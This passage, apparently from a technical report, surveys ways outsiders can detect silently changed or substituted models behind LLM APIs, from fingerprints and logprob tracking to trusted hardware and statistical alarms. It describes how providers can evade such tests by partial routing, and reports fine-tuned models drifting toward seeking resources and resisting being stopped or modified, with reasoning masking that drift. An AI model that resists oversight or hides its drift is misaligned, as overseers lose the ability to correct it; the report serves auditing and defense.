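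A neural network turns the replies into a list of numbers. LLMmap then calculates how far this list is from the one stored for each known model, using the Euclidean distance:

d(u, v) = √Σ_i (u_i − v_i)²

Here *u* is the list for the endpoint and *v* is the list for a known model. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the endpoint's list were (3, 4). A known model with the list (3, 1) would be at a distance of 3 and one with the list (8, 4) at a distance of 5, so LLMmap would identify the endpoint as the first model.

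*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that LLMmap can identify 42 model versions. But LLMmap always names the closest entry in its library, even when the endpoint serves a model that the library lacks. In that case, only an unusually large distance suggests that the match is wrong.

### Why fingerprints miss small updates

Companies that build products on a language model add their own system prompts and choose their own temperatures. A fingerprint can identify the model inside such a product only if it stays the same under all these settings. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) explain in *AdaptPrint* that earlier methods were designed to be insensitive to them.

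A fingerprint that barely changes when the system prompt changes is a poor detector of small updates. It will probably also barely change after an update to the weights that affects the replies by a similar amount. If the update is only a new system prompt, the fingerprint is meant to stay the same.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran LLMmap on OpenAI's official GPT-5 mini endpoint and found an average distance of 14.57 from the library entry, with a standard deviation of 3.82. They treated any distance above 18.21, which is 25 percent more than that average, as suspicious. Even the official endpoint would exceed this limit whenever its distance was one standard deviation above average. A stricter limit would cause more false alarms, so an update that moves the fingerprint by less than this ordinary variation is likely to go unnoticed.

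Existing fingerprinting methods aim to be insensitive to system prompts but don't fully succeed. Li and colleagues hid 12 models behind 18 different system prompts and tried to identify each model from a list of 27 candidates. LLMmap identified the right model 36.6 percent of the time when its reference library was built with a single general system prompt. The best of the other earlier methods was right 48.1 percent of the time.

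AdaptPrint, their own method, was right 80.6 percent of the time. It starts with a question suited to the service, such as a question about containers for a software assistant, and then uses the service's reply to test the candidates:

1. Each candidate answers the same question.
2. Each candidate continues the service's reply from a point partway through.
3. The service and the candidates answer a follow-up question about the reply.

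AdaptPrint scores how closely each candidate's text matches the service's in meaning and wording, then picks the candidate with the highest total. Much of its accuracy comes from repeating this with several starting questions. It was right between 56 and 66 percent of the time with one question, and reached 80.6 percent only with three.

AdaptPrint is better than LLMmap at identifying the model behind an unknown system prompt, but not necessarily at detecting updates. If a provider rewrote its system prompt, AdaptPrint should still identify the same model and so miss the change.

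### Identifying a model by its random choices

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Bruckner asked four models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47, Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, and GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57. Miao and colleagues' test of resellers also relies on such biases.

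In July 2026, Bruckner extended this to 165 models on OpenRouter. The test has 10 requests, for things like a random city, a favorite color or a coin flip, each written in four languages. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times, and collecting the answers cost about $34.

To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each prompt:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

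Here *p* and *q* are the shares of each answer from the two models, and *H* measures how evenly the answers are spread. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. If one model says "heads" 90 percent of the time and the other says it 50 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.15. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all the prompts.

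The distance predicts a model's family moderately well. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor, which was correct for 59.5 percent of models, compared with 18.4 percent expected by chance. Some errors arose because further training had changed a model so much that it no longer resembled the rest of its family. For instance, Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers were closer to those of Alibaba's Qwen models.

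Checking whether an endpoint serves one particular model is easier. The auditor compares the endpoint's answers with answers from a trusted source of that model, and accepts the endpoint's claim if the distance between them is below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the auditor rejects fewer true claims but accepts more false ones. The equal error rate is the value of these two error rates at the threshold where they are the same.

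Bruckner's equal error rate was 7.3 percent, which means the test rejected 7.3 percent of true claims and accepted the same share of false ones. With only eight of the prompts, or about 120 requests, the rate rose to 10.6 percent.

An error rate of 7.3 percent is high for an auditor who expects most endpoints to serve the right model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong one. The test would catch about 46 of them, but it would also flag about 69 endpoints that serve the right model, so most of its flags would be wrong. An auditor could use the test to choose which endpoints to examine more closely.

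The rate would also be higher in many real audits. Bruckner measured it by comparing two halves of the same model's answers, collected over the same period. When the answers came from different hosts, the distances were larger:

| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two hosts | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the trusted answers came from a different host. To avoid rejecting honest hosts, an auditor has to tolerate distances of 0.2 or more, and many updates could fall within that tolerance. Bruckner did not measure how much a model's answers change over several months.

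In 10 of 34 comparisons between hosts, the distance was above the lowest 5 percent of distances between different models. Since 95 percent of pairs of different models also exceeded that threshold, Bruckner overstates the result by describing these hosts as differing more than two distinct models typically do. Some hosts may have been serving an altered model, and Bruckner lists approved quantization and updated weights among the innocent explanations.

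The test also excludes models that always reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series, because their first visible word comes only after that reasoning. The excluded models include some of the flagship models that regulators would most want to check.

In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) get more information from each request by asking for 294 numbers between 1 and 355 in a single reply. Their classifier uses the frequency of each number and the order of the numbers. It identified the right model among 51 candidates 92.72 percent of the time from one reply and 97.12 percent from four.

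However, the training and test sets were random splits of one collection of replies. The result therefore shows that the classifier can recognize more replies from the same collection, but gives little evidence of how well it would perform after a change of host or system prompt. All 51 models were also in the library, so the classifier was never tested on a model outside it.

### A test that failed on new models

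Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested a clue that is even easier to obtain. Many APIs report how many tokens the customer's prompt contained, and models that divide text into tokens the same way should produce similar counts. A hidden system prompt may add a fixed number to every count, so Chen checked whether the difference between two endpoints' counts stayed constant across prompts.

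For example, if one endpoint reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and another reports 15, 23 and 34, the difference is always 3 and the score is 1. If the second endpoint's last count is 36 instead, only two of the three differences are 3 and the score is 0.67.

Chen compared 12 pairs of endpoints using 30 texts. Six pairs came from the same model family and six did not, and a threshold of 0.725 separated the two groups perfectly. Chen then applied the same threshold to 12 new pairs but could score only six, because the other endpoints limited the number of requests, blocked access or left out the token counts. The test recognized two of the four same-family pairs, a sensitivity of 50 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 15 to 85 percent), and correctly rejected both pairs from different families.

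One missed pair, dated versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, scored 0.43. The undated names for the same two products had scored 0.79 in the first stage. Chen can't say whether the tokenizer, the hidden instructions or the route to the model caused the difference. The providers also report these counts themselves, so the counts aren't an independent check.

Chen's perfect first result would have been misleading without further testing. Fingerprints whose accuracy was measured on a single collection of models, such as Meng and colleagues', have not been tested further in this way.

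### An audit of resellers

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to investigate what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 of these services, which appeared in the work behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025 they tested eight models at three of the resellers, making 24 endpoints in all. The table shows which model LLMmap named when it wasn't the one advertised:

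| Model advertised | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | match |
| GPT-5 mini | match, but distant | match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | match, but distant | match | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | match | match | match |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek V3-0324 | match, but distant | Gemma 2 9B |
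| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | match | DeepSeek Chat |

Eleven of the 24 resold endpoints (45.83 percent) failed LLMmap's test. To estimate how often LLMmap makes mistakes, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three of which served a different model from the one they claimed. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3 percent of the time and missed a substitution 5 percent of the time. At the 3 percent rate, fewer than one of the 24 resold endpoints would be expected to fail by mistake.

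The real error rate may be higher. The researchers controlled the settings of their own endpoints, but a reseller may add a system prompt, and LLMmap did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests when the system prompt was unknown. Some of the 11 failures also don't look like attempts to save money. In two cases LLMmap's match was a larger model from the same developer, and in two others it was a newer one. Only four of the 11 matches were to a different developer's model.

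Even when a test correctly detects that an endpoint isn't serving the advertised model, it may misidentify the substitute. LLMmap matched GPT-5 at resellers A and E to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model of that size would be unlikely to come so close, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is about as large, solved 3 percent of the problems when the researchers tested it. The match distances for the two endpoints (20.9 and 23.5) were also greater than for the official GPT-5 (13.1), so GLM-4-9B may only have been the nearest entry in LLMmap's library.

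The evidence is better that many of the endpoints differed from the official ones in some way. The researchers also ran Gao and colleagues' MMD test, which found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons between a reseller and the official API. The test had raised false alarms in about 5 percent of trials on the researchers' own endpoints, so about three false alarms would be expected in 66 comparisons.

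A fingerprint can match the expected model even when accuracy is much lower than through the official API. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was 83.82 percent through Google's API and about 37 percent through each reseller. On a legal test, accuracy was 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers than through Google's API. The MMD test found a difference at every reseller when the prompts were harmful requests.

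Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. They can't confirm this, and the nearly identical drop at three services could also come from a shared supplier or from the way the test handled resold replies. Whatever the cause, a provider that reduced a model's reasoning to save money might produce the same pattern of a correct fingerprint with much worse answers.

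### When a provider tries to pass

The studies above mostly assume that the provider isn't trying to fool the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, considered a provider that substitutes a cheaper model and wants to hide it. They tried several kinds of test, and most performed poorly even before the provider did anything to avoid detection.

Text classifiers could not tell an original model from its 8-bit quantized version. Cai and colleagues trained them on 10,000 replies from each version, but the classifiers were right only 49 to 52 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had been about 98 percent accurate at telling different models apart. Asking the models about themselves did not help, because they could usually name their family and developer but gave reliable answers about their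 size or precision less than 5 percent of the time.

Benchmarks also had trouble distinguishing a full model from its 8-bit version. The full version of Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test, and the 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent. The MMD test detected 8-bit weights in the smaller models less than 20 percent of the time.

The MMD test lost most of its remaining power when a provider tried to evade detection by sending only some of the requests to the substitute. Tests that rely on fixed, published questions were also vulnerable to evasion. Cai and colleagues concluded that no method based on software alone could reliably catch a determined provider. A pass is therefore weak evidence if the provider had a reason to cheat and could tell that a test was under way.

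### Two findings about logprobs

Cai and colleagues called logprobs the strongest of the software methods but not accurate enough, because the values varied with the graphics processor and the software running the model. This seems to conflict with the finding by Chauvin and colleagues that logprobs could reveal a single step of fine-tuning.

Cai and colleagues considered comparing an endpoint's logprobs with those of a trusted copy of the model on another machine, while Chauvin's group compared averaged readings from an endpoint with earlier readings from the same endpoint.

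The difference is easier to see if each reading is split into three parts:

reading = m + h + e

Here *m* is the value the model would give under ideal conditions, *h* is a constant shift caused by the hardware and software, and *e* is a random fluctuation. Averaging makes *e* smaller but doesn't affect *h*. When the auditor compares the endpoint with a copy on another machine, the two values of *h* differ, so a gap remains even if the models are identical. When the auditor compares the endpoint with its own past, *h* is the same and cancels out, provided the host hasn't changed its setup.

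Suppose the random error in each reading, *e*, has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the two machines' logprobs differ by 0.05. Averaging 25 readings on each side reduces the random error in the difference to about 0.006. Comparing the endpoint with its own past would then clearly reveal an update that moves the logprob by 0.02. But comparing it with the other machine would show a gap of about 0.05 even without an update, and the auditor could not tell whether the model or the hardware caused it.

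The results are therefore compatible. Repeatedly measuring logprobs from one endpoint gives good evidence that something changed, but a single comparison with a copy of the model hosted elsewhere gives weaker evidence about which model is running.

### Trusted hardware

A provider that cooperates can give much stronger evidence. For example, it can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware calculates a hash of the software and model weights it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the input changes. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the expected one.

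A hash of the weights, unlike a fingerprint, would reveal even the smallest update. A developer could publish the hash without publishing the weights, so the method could also work for closed models.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama-3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without this protection:

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
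| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

A busy server produced only 3 percent fewer tokens per second, but customers waited 16 percent longer for the first token. These figures come from a small model on a single processor. The largest models run on many processors, and the slowdown from protecting all of them could be different.

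The provider also has to install suitable hardware and let outsiders examine the software, because otherwise outsiders won't know what the hash represents. Customers then have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. The attestation covers only what the protected area loads, so a router or safety filter on another machine could change without changing the hash.

### Checking replies against a trusted copy

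An auditor with a copy of the model can also rerun some of the provider's work, but requiring identical text is too strict. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to two models, using several hosts and their own local copies and always taking the most probable token, and the replies never matched exactly.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure the size of each mismatch instead. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on how common serving software makes random choices. The software adds a random number to each token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total:

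chosen token = the *i* that maximizes z_i + T × g_i

Here *z_i* is the raw score, *T* is the temperature and *g_i* is the random number. If the provider shares its seed, the auditor can generate the same random numbers and should nearly always get the same token. In the researchers' tests, over 98 percent of tokens matched.

When the tokens differ, the auditor calculates how far the provider's token fell short of the expected one. Suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for "Canberra" and 0.6 for "Sydney", the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.3, and the temperature is 1. Adding each random number to its score gives 2.1 and 1.9, so the auditor expects "Canberra". If the provider returned "Sydney", the gap is 0.2. Small differences in arithmetic can cause an occasional small gap, but a different model will produce more gaps or larger ones.

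Averaging these gaps over 300 tokens was enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). A subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results at 8-bit precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

When the provider and auditor used different processors for Qwen3-30B, a simple average of the gaps still could not reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1. Two standard software packages also differed from each other by about as much as the 8-bit change did. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

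The provider does no extra computing, but the auditor needs enough hardware to run the model. Checking finished text is typically three to five times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens together. The auditor can also check a sample instead of all the text. If the model is open, anyone can run the check without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers. For a closed model, the developer would have to give an auditor a copy of the weights or access to one.

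Karvonen and colleagues also developed a version that needs far fewer tokens. The provider saves a compressed record of the model's internal calculations as it writes, and the auditor compares this with the same record from the trusted copy. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. The records added less than 1 byte per token to the reply in easy cases and about 7 bytes in a hard one. However, they show only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated the text.

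### A hidden mark in the reply

An auditor can avoid rerunning the model if the provider agrees to mark its output. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, place the mark in the short summary of its reasoning that some models show with an answer. The auditor secretly assigns each model a set of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts these tokens in a summary and calculates

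Z = (C − μ) / σ

where *C* is the count, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. If genuine summaries contain 80 of the tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a summary containing 50 has a Z of −3.75 and probably came from another model.

Checking a summary takes almost no resources, but the auditor has to train an add-on for every model in advance and keep the token sets secret. The mark identifies only a model's family and size, so an updated model of the same family and size could still pass. If the provider generates the summary separately from the answer, the test gives no evidence of where the answer came from.

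### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show mathematically that it ran a particular model, without revealing the weights or relying on special hardware. This offers the strongest guarantee, but it is extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system from 2025 that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

Another system, from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If every token required a separate pass, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to improve enormously before a provider could use them for ordinary traffic.

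### Connecting the served model to a review

These methods could help outsiders link an API's answers to the system its provider had evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let them do this. A developer could publish a hash of the exact weights in its safety report, and trusted hardware could confirm that the API was running those weights. If the developer later updated the weights, their hash would no longer match the one in the report.

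A matching hash would not show that the model was evaluated adequately, or at all. The hardware would also sign the hash of an untested model, and a check against a trusted copy would pass if the auditor's copy had received the same untested update. The auditor would still need review records for the weights with that hash.

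## What does an alarm prove?

An alarm means that a service's recent replies differ from its earlier ones by more than the method's threshold. An auditor still has to find out whether the service changed, what caused the change and whether it affects safety.

### Why an unchanged model gives varying readings

Much of the variation in logprobs comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

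*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time. It argues that the main cause of the varying order is not, as many programmers assumed, that the processor's parts work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times.

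According to the article, the cause is instead the size of the batch. When a server has many requests to process, each processor core can complete its own sums. When it has only a few, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions. A customer's logprobs therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. They can also depend on the type of processor and the version of the software.

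These small differences can also change the text. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent GPT-4o mini the same prompts 20 or 30 times each at temperature zero and got about five to seven different replies per prompt. The study was small. Oddly, a Llama model on Nicholson's own machine gave two or three different replies per prompt, although it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed and should have given only one.

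Changes in traffic can cause a statistical test to raise a false alarm. A permutation test is valid only if, when nothing has changed, any reading could equally well have come from either date. If the service was busy on one date and quiet on the other, the readings may differ even though the model is the same. Chauvin and colleagues compared whole days, which should even out differences between day and night but not those between weekdays and weekends.

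A provider could remove this source of variation by making its software add numbers in the same order for every batch size, though this would make the software somewhat slower. An outsider can only measure the variation and allow for it.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Even a very reliable test will raise many false alarms if an auditor repeats it often enough. The logprob study made about 375,000 hourly comparisons over 42.8 endpoint-years. A test that raises a false alarm once in every thousand comparisons would have raised about 375 of them, ten times the 37 changes the study reported.

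Those false alarms would have come in clusters, because each hour's comparison used almost the same readings as the one before. If each cluster lasted ten hours, the false alarms would have formed about 38 separate incidents, still as many as the researchers reported.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole study below 5 percent, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 1 in 7.5 million for each comparison. A program that estimates p-values by random shuffling would need millions of shuffles every hour for every endpoint.

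Chauvin and colleagues instead required the gap between two days' logprobs to be greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. If the gaps were normally distributed, a value that extreme would practically never occur by chance. But their distribution is unknown, and some distributions could produce such a value as often as once in 145 readings, or about 2,600 times in the whole study. The true number is probably far lower, especially with the 1.0 threshold, but the researchers had no confirmed changes to check the rule against. They could have measured how often it flags an unchanged model by running it for several months on a server they controlled.

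The rule also reduces the test's power, especially on endpoints with variable readings. If the gap on one endpoint averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it has to reach 1.5 to raise an alarm. The probabilities of the listed tokens would then have to change by a factor of about 4.5 on average.

A gradual update could go completely undetected. Suppose a provider moves its customers to a new model over ten days, and the old and new models are 5.0 apart on this scale. Comparing each day with the day before would show a gap of only about 0.5.

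Some trade-off between false alarms and missed changes is unavoidable. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proves this for a prompt on which two tokens tie until an update breaks the tie. With *n* replies from before the update and *n* from after, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test must add up to at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. This minimum is about 6 percent with three replies on each side and 0.05 percent with ten.

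### Adding up small shifts

Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from factory quality control, might work better than their rule. It adds up small deviations over time, so a shift too small to stand out in any one reading can still raise an alarm if it lasts. For each new reading, the auditor calculates

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here *x_t* is how far the reading is above its usual average, in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The auditor reports a change when the total *C_t* exceeds a limit *h*. If *k* is 0.5 and the readings are 1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.9, the successive totals are 0.7, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.0. A second total can track readings below the average.

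With *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 10, this method would detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 20 hourly readings. Using both totals, it would raise a false alarm about once every eight years per endpoint, or about five times in 42.8 endpoint-years. These figures assume independent, normally distributed readings. Readings that rise and fall with traffic would cause more false alarms, so an auditor would have to set *h* from the endpoint's own history.

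### A test that allows constant checking

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, handle repeated testing differently. Their test detects changes in a particular behavior, such as the toxicity of a model's language, and the auditor can check the result after every prompt without increasing the overall false-alarm rate.

The auditor sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates both replies from 0 to 1. The test then works like a series of bets that the two models differ. The bettor starts with $1 and, after each prompt, multiplies the money by

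(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where *b* and *b′* are the scores of the original and current models. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from the earlier prompts which scores are typical of which model. The tolerance ε sets how large a difference the auditor is willing to ignore.

If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the bettor ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reports a change only at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, however often they check the balance. If the network's bets gain 10 percent on every prompt, the bettor reaches $20 after 32 prompts.

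Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three open models and saved ten versions of each along the way. Even for the versions of Llama 3 that had changed least, the test detected the change almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of trials with unchanged models, or at most one in the 24 trials for each model.

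The 5 percent limit applies to one comparison of two models. An auditor who ran the test on 189 endpoints could expect up to nine false alarms. Raising the target to $1,000 would reduce that to at most 0.2, and would take only 2.3 times as many prompts if the rate of winning stayed steady. But the test needs far more text than logprob tracking.

### What caused the change

A real change in the replies can have many causes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* lists fine-tuning, quantization, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and new system prompts, as well as different processors or compiler settings and routing errors that send requests to a badly configured server. Any of these can shift the probabilities after the letter "x" or break a tie between two tokens, so the alarm may look the same for each.

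The timing of an alarm may hint at its cause. If every model at one inference host shifts in the same hour, new hardware or software is more likely than new weights for all of them. *Hardware and software platform inference* (2024) describes a method that uses small numerical differences to work out what equipment a model is running on. The method might show that the equipment changed, but the provider could have updated the weights at the same time.

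Chauvin and colleagues think a provider should disclose any systematic change that affects the outputs, whatever its cause, because any such change can prevent researchers from repeating an experiment.

A provider could object that announcing every change would bury the important notices. At the rate the researchers measured, the 36 endpoints they monitored at Nebius would have about 31 large changes a year, plus many smaller ones below the alarm limit. If each had its own announcement, customers might soon stop reading them and miss the one about a weaker safety filter.

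The provider could avoid this by recording every change in a log that programs can read, and emailing customers only about changes to weights, system prompts and safety filters. The full log would still be necessary because maintenance can also cause serious problems. The faults that made Claude's replies worse in 2025 were in Anthropic's infrastructure. A provider also can't announce a fault it hasn't noticed, so an outside alarm may be useful even when nobody is hiding anything.

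### Measuring a change in safety

The size of an alarm is a poor guide to its importance for safety. New hardware could shift many logprobs without making the model more dangerous, while an update that changes the replies only slightly could make the model more willing to help with a crime. An update's stated purpose may also be a poor guide. Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 3 on ordinary language tasks. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and recognizing stereotypes, became more toxic than a version that someone else had trained to refuse less.

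Kaplan, who had found that earlier studies of drift didn't state the smallest change they could detect, built a test that does. It has three sets of questions:

- Self-interest: 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model declines resources or powers that its task doesn't require.
- Oversight: 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- Harmful requests: 35 requests that it should refuse.

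Another language model classifies each reply as acceptable or not, and Kaplan measures drift as the change in the percentage of acceptable replies.

He began with a null test, which compares a model with itself. Each of 40 model versions and settings answered the self-interest questions twice, and the difference was statistically significant in two cases, the number expected by chance at the 5 percent level.

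He then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering, while Llama 3.1 8B has no separate reasoning phase. The comparison model had the same amount of training on correct advice only, so that any difference came from the harmful content and not from fine-tuning itself.

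Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 times the standard error, which is the change the test would catch 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent significance level. For self-interest, it was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For harmful requests, which Kaplan asked in only one wording each, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions, so reducing it from 20 points to 5 would take about 560 harmful requests instead of 35. A better judge would help much less, since most of the noise came from the tested models' own randomness.

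### Drift that reasoning concealed

The results for Qwen depended heavily on whether it reasoned before answering. This table shows the change in the percentage of acceptable self-interest replies, compared with the version trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
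| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan could not detect drift until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, drift in the same weights grew steadily with the harmful share, although the drift measured at 25 percent is within the noise. The medical answers followed the same pattern. The version trained on 75 percent harmful advice gave harmful answers to 2 percent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with it off.

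In a separate run of the 75 percent version, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning concealed most of the drift, which fell from 21 points to 5. Kaplan also checked whether the written reasoning contained the bad behavior that the answers lacked, but unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer made up less than 2 percent of cases. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly.

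A safety test of a reasoning model applies only to the reasoning settings that the tester used. Outside auditors may be unable to test every setting in use. Some providers don't let customers turn reasoning off, but the provider itself, or a customer with more options, may shorten it to save money.

Averaging scores across different behaviors can also hide drift. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behavior, the overall score of the 100 percent version fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

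Kaplan's study tested two small open models that he had altered himself, not updates made by a provider. It is unknown whether reasoning conceals drift as well in a large commercial model. His precision would also be hard to match from outside, because a customer can't choose the server. Readings of the same unmodified model differed between servers by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift he could detect.

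### A cheap alarm followed by a slower test

Chauvin and colleagues propose using logprob tracking as a first check that prompts a more thorough investigation, and Richter and colleagues suggest a similar role for their test. Adding a test like Kaplan's gives a two-stage design, in which a sensitive monitor that is cheap to run operates all the time, and an alarm triggers a slower measurement of the behavior that matters for safety.

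Kaplan's experiments show why both stages are useful. His fine-tuning was much more extensive than many of the changes that logprob tracking can detect, so the monitor would probably have raised an alarm for every version, including the one trained on correct advice. An auditor could not have used those alarms to tell which versions had become more harmful. These versions were hard to identify even from direct measurements of Qwen's internal state, because training on correct advice shifted the reading associated with seeking power about twice as much as the harmful content then shifted it further.

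An auditor could run the design as follows:

1. Before any alarm, save the model's replies to the safety questions, with reasoning on and off where the provider allows it. Ask every question twice, to measure the ordinary variation.
2. Check the endpoint every hour with a cheap method.
3. After an alarm, collect new readings over several days to confirm that the change has lasted.
4. If it has, ask the safety questions again and compare each behavior separately.

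Confirming each alarm with a second test lets the auditor use a more sensitive alarm than the field study did. If a test that is wrong once in a thousand times raised 375 false alarms, and the auditor repeated it with new readings after each one, the second test would confirm fewer than one of them on average. This assumes that whatever caused the first false alarm is gone by the second test, so the auditor has a reason to wait several days between the two.

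The second stage also adds few replies over a year because it is rarely needed. Asking Kaplan's 395 questions twice in each reasoning mode takes 1,580 replies. At the rate of change in the logprob study, testing an endpoint would take about 1,400 replies a year after the initial set, compared with 577,000 if the auditor asked all the questions every day. More sensitive alarms would raise the number, but daily testing would take fewer replies only if there were hundreds of alarms a year.

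The safety questions can also produce false alarms. Testing three behaviors in two reasoning modes takes six comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each uses the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26 percent. Correcting for this would increase the smallest detectable drift by about a quarter.

If the second stage finds no drift, the auditor should report how much it could have missed. Kaplan could say that, with reasoning on, the version trained on 75 percent harmful advice was within 3 points of the comparison model on self-interest, before allowing for differences between servers. The same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off, so an auditor would also have to state which settings the result covers.

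## Which updates would outside monitoring miss?

Only the providers know how many changes the field studies missed. But a company sometimes publishes an account of a change that went wrong, with its cause and dates, and an outsider can work out from it what a monitor could have seen:

| Incident | What changed | Duration | Company's account | Could API monitoring reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
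| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Not stated | After users found the new line | Probably not |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model in ChatGPT | About 5 days | 2 May | Only through an alias that followed ChatGPT |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt of the bot on X | Several hours | The next day | Probably not |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that gave the bot on X its instructions | 16 hours | Within a week | Probably not |
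| Claude, August–September 2025 | Routing and serving software | About 6 weeks | September | Yes, for some requests |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Settings, session handling and system prompt | 34, 15 and 4 days | Late April | No |
| OpenAI internal model, 2026 | Model and safeguards | Not stated | 20 July | No |

Most of these cases became public because users complained or a chatbot posted something outrageous, and none involved deliberately substituting another model. They are not a representative sample of updates, so they can show how monitoring fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

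### Faults that affect only some requests

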